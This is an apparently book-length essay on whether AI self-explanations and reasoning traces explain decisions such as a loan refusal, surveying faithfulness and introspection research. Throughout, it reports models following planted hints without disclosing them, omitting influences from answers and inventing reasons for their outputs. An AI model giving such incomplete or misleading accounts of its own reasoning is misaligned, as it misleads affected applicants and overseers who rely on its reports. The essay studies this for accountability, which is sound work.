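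Much may therefore depend on how courts interpret the words "actually applied". If they mean only the rules that the bank adopted and ran, the bank can comply without finding out how the church affected her application. If they also cover patterns that the model picked up in training, the bank has to look for those patterns before it can give an honest explanation. The second reading fits CK's case better, because the Court insisted on an explanation of the assessment that actually led to the refusal. It would also be much more expensive, because the bank would have to test factors that nobody there had thought of as part of the decision.

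## The case against counting a model's account of itself as explanation

The easiest way for the bank to find out whether the sentence about the church affected the refusal would be to ask the model or search its reasoning trace for the word "church". Under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, the model's answer would not count as a legal explanation. Two papers, one on explanations that users request and the other on reasoning traces, go further and argue that such texts don't explain a model's output at all.

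### Another run of the same model

When an employee asks a model why it refused a loan, the software runs the model again to generate a reply. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that an explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity behind the refusal. If the model has no access to any of these while it generates the reply, the reply can't reflect them.

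Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still isn't based on any inspection of how the model produced that answer.

Sarkar's example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar still thinks a model's accounts of itself can help people think. He proposes that a system respond to "why?" with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer.

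The argument depends on its conditional premise. A model certainly can't read through its own parameters, but whether it can report anything about its earlier internal activity is an empirical question, which research on introspection has begun to test. Sarkar establishes that nothing in how a model generates an explanation guarantees a link to the computation it describes. An explanation could still be accurate, but its reader would need other evidence to know that.

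*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of how a model reached its answer. It accepts that traces often improve a model's answers and help people check them. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using traces treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

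Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. Soundness is an unusual requirement, because a trace that gave the applicant's churchgoing as the reason to refuse her would fail it even though it named the real cause. Most of their argument depends on the other two requirements.

Barez and colleagues expect reasoning traces to fall short as explanations because a model computes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 times 12 is 144, calculate the root, and match the question to similar ones from training, all at once. The trace will probably describe only one of these routes. If someone deletes that step, the model may still answer 12 by another route. Barez and colleagues acknowledge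 that the evidence about these mechanisms is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers can check a trace only if they know what caused the answer, and they usually don't. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues got around this by adding a cause themselves. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

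Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a later form of the test, which works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a wrong option, say D. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D. If it still answers B, or moves to C, the hint has not demonstrably worked.
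4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Steps 1 to 3 are a counterfactual test because only the hint changes. Using a wrong option makes it less likely that the model switched for a good reason unrelated to the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. In another experiment, training made models rely on hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

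Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, or 41,832 runs in all. They switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

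The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young counted an acknowledgement:

| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a word search and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
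| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. The other method accepted any trace that contained telltale words, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and used three models to judge the rest. So almost every trace affected by the professor's opinion seems to have mentioned it, but many of them didn't present it as a reason for the answer. A reader of such a trace would at least know that the professor's opinion was there.

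DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies. A mention rate from one experiment therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), a study of 9,154 trials with 11 leading models, reports a much lower figure. In the 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models' step-by-step reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7 per cent of the time. But Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one such trial, a tag marked a wrong meaning of "GDP" as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right meaning without mentioning the tag. The tag had not changed the answer, so its omission is poor evidence of unfaithfulness.

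Mehta's attempts to raise the rate are more useful. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not change the rate significantly (it was 21.8 per cent). When the instructions told them to look for hints and report them, every reply in the main experiment reported them. In a smaller experiment, however, the same instruction coincided with a fall in accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and a rise in how often the models followed misleading hints, from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent.

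With that instruction, models also appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that contained none. This figure may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted cases where a model replied that there were no hints. Even so, a bank should not expect to solve the problem by adding "list everything that influenced you" to its instructions.

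Whether a model mentions using a hint also depends on the kind of help the hint gives. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple and complex hints across eleven models. Every model sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, even after the researchers subtracted how often it would have chosen the same option with no hint. This adjusted rate varied about tenfold between models. The models rarely used complex hints without mentioning them, except for Qwen3.5-122B, which did so at a rate 17 percentage points above the baseline.

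A likely reason is that a model has to write out some working before it can use a complex hint, and the working reveals the hint. The sentence about the church seems closer to a simple hint, since it can influence a model without any written working.

### Traces without planted hints

Failures also occur without planted hints, though models may treat such hints as odd interruptions and produce more reliable traces on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) added no hints and asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time.

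The two arguments can't both be right, so the comparison described in the trace can't fully account for both answers. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards "yes" or "no" on some questions and produced arguments to match. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 per cent in one commercial model, but was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on.

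Those last two rates are reassuring, but the method detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction. A model that consistently favoured the more famous of two things, but cited their size in its reasoning, could go undetected. In 2026, the same lead author documented a tendency of this kind in the effect of religion on loan decisions.

The 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues also documents errors that a model corrects without mentioning the correction. In one trace, the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later adds it to the other sides as 13, the correct length. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter. The model must have obtained the 13 in some way the trace leaves out.

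*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to find further cases in everyday prompts. In one, the model chose the television programme *Phineas and Ferb*, and the trace contained the explanation that it was a big hit. The researchers list this trace as unfaithful. They also found traces that contained no false claims but left out too much for a reader to predict what the model would do. The paper reports individual examples and leaves a systematic count to future work.

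### Explanations that come with or after the answer

All the rates so far concern the text before the answer. The bank would more likely base its letter on the text the model produced with the refusal, or on an explanation an employee requested later.

Young searched both the trace and the final answer text for words related to the hint. Across the 12 models, the traces contained such words about 87.5 per cent of the time and the answers about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The answers may instead omit the hint because the questions asked for a single option, and a short answer leaves out most of what was in the trace. In either case, the answer is the text that reaches a customer, and it was much less likely than the trace to mention the hint.

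The clearest case of a mistaken explanation is still Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method and left out what Barez and colleagues call its lookup-table shortcuts. They present the case as evidence about traces, but the model gave its account after answering, so the case supports Sarkar's argument more directly. A system that learned to explain sums from text written by people could be expected to describe the schoolbook method. A single case involving a small model doesn't show how often requested explanations are wrong.

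Mehta's study seems at first to show that later explanations are better than traces. After each reply, the researcher asked in the same conversation whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. The model confirmed seeing the hint in 99.4 per cent of the ordinary trials. Mehta concludes that the models had noticed the hints and deliberately left them out.

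The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by processing the text again, as Sarkar's account predicts. The wording of the follow-up question also encouraged the model to answer yes, as Mehta acknowledges.

The study's totals are hard to reconcile too. They include 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, didn't mention it and then denied it in the follow-up, but the reported confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials. Perhaps some models confirmed seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. If so, those later explanations were wrong about what the van buyer wants to know.

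Another experiment tested whether a model's statements about itself change when only the surrounding wording changes. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate their own discomfort from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as clearing their internal buffers and returning them to a neutral state, but it had no effect on the task.

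After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. They fell less, or not at all, after the models used a tool that claimed only to check the system's status. Szeider varied the tool's description and its response separately, and found that the description was the main cause of the drop. Telling the models to ignore such language didn't remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

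Szeider points out that the ratings could still have been faithful in one sense. The tool's description may have changed something inside the model that the ratings then reflected, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

This study concerns reports about a model's state, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can give its reasons for refusing a loan. The study would be more relevant if the bank used the model's stated confidence to decide which applications an employee should check, because the model might report more confidence after a step called "calibration" even if the step had done nothing.

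### Whether silence makes a trace unfaithful

The main objection to the hint experiments is that a trace can leave something out without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any account of a vast parallel computation in a few paragraphs leaves things out. In their view, the hint test shows only whether a trace reports one particular influence.

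They repeated the test with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination, the test classed at least 80 per cent of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced the traces classed as unfaithful with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many combinations, and in up to 60 per cent. With two larger models, the highest figure was 72 per cent. Where the answer changed, it had depended on the trace, even though the trace didn't mention the hint.

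In another test, researchers trained a model to forget one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

These results are good evidence that many silent traces influence the answer. But they measure whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace identifies the causes of the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several tests of this kind, including one that cuts a trace off after each sentence to see whether the answer is already settled. The paper warns that a trace can pass this test and still be unfaithful, and that a trace written after the model has settled on its answer can still be faithful.

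Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Write x for the question and x′ for the same question with a hint. Write c for the trace that the model generates from x, and c′ for the one it generates from x′. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has that question and that trace. Then, averaging over many questions,

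direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the trace the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint while keeping the trace the model wrote with it.

The bank could apply the same method to the sentence about the church. Suppose the model refuses 40 per cent of the time when the application omits that sentence and the model wrote the trace without seeing it. Refusals rise to 45 per cent if the bank puts the sentence back in the application but keeps the old trace, and to 60 per cent if it leaves the sentence out but uses a trace that the model wrote after seeing it. The direct effect would be 5 percentage points and the indirect effect 20. The sentence might have led the model to write more about caution in the second trace without ever mentioning the church.

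Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind. When the hint was a professor's opinion, traces that didn't mention it still raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models and on all three question sets. Generally, the direct effect was larger when the hint was a hidden label containing the answer, and the indirect effect was larger when it was a pattern of black squares beside the options.

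One weakness is that the model the researchers used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Some of the traces classed as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. The researchers repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

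Their argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. They generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a sample of a given size would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, that chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 traces. They take the increase as a sign that a single trace is merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as the number of traces grows. A model that mentioned the hint in 13 per cent of its traces on every question would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent, with 16 traces.

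They reply that the chance barely rose for the black squares and the hidden label in the small models, which suggests that the type of hint determines whether the model can mention it at all. That is possible, but a very low rate of mention per trace would look much the same. The van buyer's refusal also came from one trace, and other traces the model might have written don't help her.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case that the defence of incompleteness doesn't cover, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same. The hint must have influenced the answer without going through the trace, so the trace no longer represents the computation that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava would call this a large direct effect with little or no indirect effect. They also found direct effects, so the two papers disagree less about the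 facts than their framing suggests.

How much an answer depends on the trace also varies with the question. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a one-word mistake into the traces of four small models. On questions that mainly tested knowledge, the mistake affected the model's probability for its original answer in 4 per cent of cases in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. They suggest that models depend on the trace when they can't recall the answer. A convincing trace may therefore matter least to the answer when the question is easy and in English.

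Measurements inside models also suggest that a model can use something without writing about it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions both directly and after a trace. Removing the internal features that were active in both cases lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features. Yet in a case study, some of the features that mattered most had no counterpart in the words of the trace.

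Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the text of the trace matches computation that mattered to the decision, and a partial account can meet that standard. If faithfulness instead means naming the factors that caused the output, a trace that omits a decisive factor is less faithful, even if every sentence in it contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues are closer to this second view, since they expect a trace to include the causes that matter, though not to match the internal computation step for step.

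The stricter meaning is the useful one for the van buyer. Suppose the sentence about the church made the model write a more cautious trace, and the caution led to the refusal. The trace would then be a real part of how the model reached its decision, and Zaman and Srivastava would be right that not mentioning the church doesn't make it a sham. But the buyer could read the whole trace and still conclude that she only had to pay down her debts.

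## The case for treating a model's account of itself as evidence

An unreliable account can still be useful, even though a trace that never mentions the church could mislead the van buyer. Courts give some weight to evidence from witnesses who forget and misjudge things, after asking how well placed they were to know. Some researchers treat a model's self-reports similarly. They set up cases where they already know the right answer, count how often the model's report matches it, and try to train the model to match more often.

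### What a model could know that an observer could not

A model's account of itself is most useful as evidence when the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same data about its behaviour lacks. A bank employee who had read a thousand of the model's decisions could predict that it would refuse most applicants with a debt ratio of 44 per cent. If the model made the same prediction on the same grounds, its account would provide no additional evidence.

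In an early test, reported in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses. A typical question was what the second letter of the model's response would be if it were asked to complete a certain sentence. The model had to answer without writing a reasoning trace. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

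Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time, and giving it more examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's, by 49.4 to 36.6 per cent.

These were simple tasks, and anyone who wants to know the second letter can just run the model. On questions about long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer. The question closest to the van buyer's was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the answer. Llama had no advantage there, predicting its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama.

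### Reporting a hidden preference

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report what drove their choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, including Macbeth choosing a flat and others choosing a loan, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. Each character takes the option with the higher score, calculated by multiplying each feature's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by its weight and adding the results.

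If Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −30 for ceiling height, and we leave out the other three features, a flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.9 = 3. A flat with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 18, so he chooses the second flat, which is smaller and has lower ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights, then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and the questions came in separate conversations, so the models couldn't look back at their earlier choices.

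The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. GPT-4o's reports therefore account for about 29 per cent of the variation in its real weights. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models to report the weights correctly for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

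The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them. For new characters and new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This is closer to the bank's situation, but common sense could explain more of the accuracy here, because a model that chooses as most people would can describe its own choices by describing how most people choose. The scores also come from averaging ten reports per character, so a single answer to a bank employee would probably be less accurate.

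An outsider could have found these weights too, since the researchers estimated the real ones from the models' choices, but asking the models takes less effort. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same effort or less. A model that works out its habits by reading its own old transcripts would not be introspecting, because anyone could read them.

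Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose in a certain way might also teach it to describe itself that way, without the description drawing on whatever drives the choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated this by training Qwen3-32B on choices alone and comparing an early copy with a later one. The early copy already chose well: its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with what it did. In the later copy these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model's reports had become accurate without any training on reporting.

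Accurate self-reporting emerged only in the largest of five sizes of Qwen3. Two of the smaller models chose well but gave reports that tended in the wrong direction, and the researchers can't explain why. So a bank can't assume that a model that makes good decisions also describes them accurately. But training only the earlier stages of a mid-sized model's computation made its reports much more accurate.

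They then took 32 new characters and, for each one, trained a small add-on to every copy. They measured which parts of the add-on mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means no resemblance, the average similarity between the two was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports came partly from the same stored preference as the choices.

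The test works without anyone reading the reports, so in principle it could be useful where nobody can check what a model says about itself. The two sets of scores overlap, so the test can separate groups of models but not individual ones. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that their reports may have been right for reasons unrelated to how the models made their choices.

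### Noticing an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether a model would notice a known concept inserted into its internal activity. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activity when the prompt was "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the pattern while a prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked the model whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text, and then identify the concept.

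Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best point in the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the publicly released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 per cent.

Suppose half of all trials in this experiment contain an injection, and count every unsuccessful trial as a "no". Even with false alarms at 3 per cent, a "yes" would be good evidence of an injection, because it would be right 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87 per cent, of the time. A "no" would be very weak evidence against one, since it would lower the chance of an injection only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

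The bank can't apply those figures to the sentence about the church. In Mehta's study, models told to look for hints often appeared to report hints in prompts that contained none.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to respond to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. It normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for bread into its activity from before the response, it accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, not just on the text it could reread. If the van buyer's bank asked the model about the refusal, the model could likewise mix an accurate statement with an invented one, and it would state both with equal confidence.

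Lindsey calls models' ability to detect and name injected concepts highly unreliable. He used only a few wordings of each prompt, training never includes injected concepts, and the injected patterns may carry meanings other than the intended word. A model may also make up any details it adds after detecting and naming the concept, such as a claim that the injection felt intense.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the experiment shows a model monitoring its own internal states. They added trials without injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between the original two answers, they often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulated prompts, the models still couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections. Their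 reports may have meant only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

Singh and colleagues also want a self-report to come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from the state itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would fail this requirement, though it might be very accurate. The requirement seems too strict for deciding whether a report counts as evidence. A smoke alarm is useful without representing smoke, as long as people know what sets it off. The finding about manipulated prompts is more damaging, because it means a self-report may be triggered by something other than the state it describes.

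In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar weakness when they repeated Lindsey's test on open models. The models could often detect that a concept had been injected without being able to name it, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

The more favourable results come from studies of the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, and think the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) set a harder task: the model had to say where the injection was, or that there was none. It concludes that models process information about their internal state before they answer. A general reaction to anything odd wouldn't be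 enough to locate the injection, though a reaction tied to each position might be.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight open models and found that their plain answers about whether someone had altered their computation carried no information. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 190 scorable trials, although its computation had been altered in 94 of them. But its stated confidence carried some information, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65 per cent of the time. Only one other model's confidence did better than chance on this measure.

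### Training a model to explain itself

If models describe themselves badly because nobody has taught them to do it well, training might help. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model learned to report injected concepts, including ones not used in its training.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to report a kind of influence that traces often omit. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The copy got both parts right on 83.4 per cent of new questions, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9 per cent,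 mostly because it rarely said that the hint made any difference.

In a similar test, the researchers replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity and asked models to predict what would happen to its answer. The trained copy was exactly right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for the untrained model.

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway it. In this one, the copy had a large advantage over the other model, although the hints were simple and always took the same form. The bank could similarly delete sentences from thousands of old applications, record which deletions changed the decision, and train a copy of its model to predict the effect. When the van buyer asks about the church, the copy would base its answer on how the model behaves.

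The copy isn't quite the model that refused her, since training changes it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The copy would learn from the bank's tests, so it could be badly wrong about influences that the bank never tested. Its main use would be to suggest which sentences in a loan file deserve a closer look. Li and colleagues say that where the stakes are high, people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods.

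### The model and its near copies

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It contrasts Binder and colleagues' result with Song, Mahowald and Hu's *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Song and colleagues argue that a model may predict itself better than a different model can simply because any model resembles itself most. To show privileged access, it would have to predict itself better than a near copy could.

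One study compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers gave each model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and also asked it in words which was better. Both methods usually picked the right sentence, but they often disagreed on the harder pairs. A model's verbal answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no sign that models have privileged access to their own internal states.

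One reply is that Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-report, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. That makes the results compatible, but similarity could still explain Llama's advantage over GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues have a better answer in another experiment, where they retrained GPT-4o on a different model's answers. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often (35.4 per cent of the time) than the old behaviour (21.7 per cent), even though the two versions were closely similar.

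Lindsey accepts much of the objection. He thinks models predict themselves well because they have access to their own learned concepts, but he would call this self-modelling and keep "introspection" for reports about a current internal state. His injection test avoids the problem of near copies because a copy given only the prompt has no information about what he injected.

Some of Li and colleagues' results support Song's side. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing what that model's internal features responded to. The previous version of Llama did about as well, at 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A model's similarity to Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it was the same model.

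This objection hardly matters for the van buyer. If a near copy of the model can accurately report whether the church affected the decision to refuse her, the bank can use the near copy. The objection matters more when nobody can check the report, because then the only reason to trust a model's account over an outsider's would be that the model had access to something the outsider lacked.

### When the answer depends on the trace

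A reasoning trace is better evidence when the model needed to write out its working to reach the answer. Suppose the bank's model has to add up the van buyer's debts from her statements. The trace lists payments of £310, £260 and £95, adds £285 for the new loan to get £950, and divides by her income of £2,500 to get 38 per cent. If the model can't do all this in one step, it has to use the figures it has written down.

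An auditor can check whether it did by changing the £95 in the trace to £195, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether the ratio comes out at 42 per cent. If it does, the trace is good evidence of how the model got the figure, and the van buyer could use it to find a misread payment.

The judgment that follows may be weaker evidence, because the model could already have been likely to refuse before it wrote anything about a bad month. Cox and colleagues could often predict small models' answers to social questions before the trace began. So the first half of a trace may deserve much more weight than the second, even though both are in the same style.

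Models also differ in how much they rely on the trace. A model that can do the sum in a single step may still write out the working, and the auditor's edit might then have no effect on the answer. The bank would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

Even a trace that passes this test can omit something that influenced it. An auditor could confirm every step of the arithmetic without learning that the model counted one payment only because of the sentence about the church.

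Researchers have also tried to detect unfaithful traces by looking at a model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a tool that translates internal states into the words they make the model more likely to write. It tracks how these words change during a trace and compares the pattern with those of traces already labelled faithful or unfaithful. The result is an outside measurement of the model rather than a self-report.

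The measure averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful traces that a tool identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 using Qwen3 and 0.737 using Llama 3.1, while the best other methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. It did best on traces with planted hints, at 0.852 and 0.884, and worst on difficult biomedical questions, at 0.641 and 0.621.

These scores are too low to settle a dispute about one loan, but they could help an auditor choose which traces to examine. The researchers got them by feeding finished traces into Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and reading those models' internal activity, although other models had written most or all of the traces. VERITAS may therefore be detecting how another model processes an unfaithful trace. That could still help a bank whose provider won't let anyone inspect the original model, but it is weaker evidence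 about what happened inside the model that refused the loan.

### From single facts to a whole decision

The successful self-reports all concern something small. A model gave five weights, named one inserted word, or predicted whether one hint would change an answer. The researchers could check whether each report was right because they had put the weight, word or hint there themselves or could measure its effect.

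The van buyer could get an answer of this kind if she asked whether the model would still have refused her without the sentence about the church. A trained copy could predict the effect, and the bank could check the prediction by deleting the sentence and running the application again. Her letter asked more broadly why the bank had refused her. The model would answer that just as readily, but nobody has a complete list of the causes to check its answer against.

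## Whether a stated reason must be the real cause of the decision

Suppose the bank tests the model and finds that it would usually have approved the van buyer's loan if she had left out the sentence about the church. The refusal letter mentioned only her debts, which are still a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. Whether the letter was wrong depends on the purpose of giving a reason.

### Reasons as reports and as commitments

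On one account, a stated reason is a claim about what caused the decision. If a bank tells an applicant "We refused because of your debts" but something else caused the refusal, the statement is false. The bank then owes the applicant a correction, even if the reason it gave was sensible.

On the other account, giving a reason commits the decision-maker to treating similar cases the same way. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued for this in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he would carry one on other days with the same forecast. Schauer's legal examples include a California case about a boy who suffocated under a sand pile. The court refused to treat the pile as an "attractive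 nuisance", a hazard likely to draw children in, and because its reasons applied to sand piles in general, it had in effect announced a rule for later cases.

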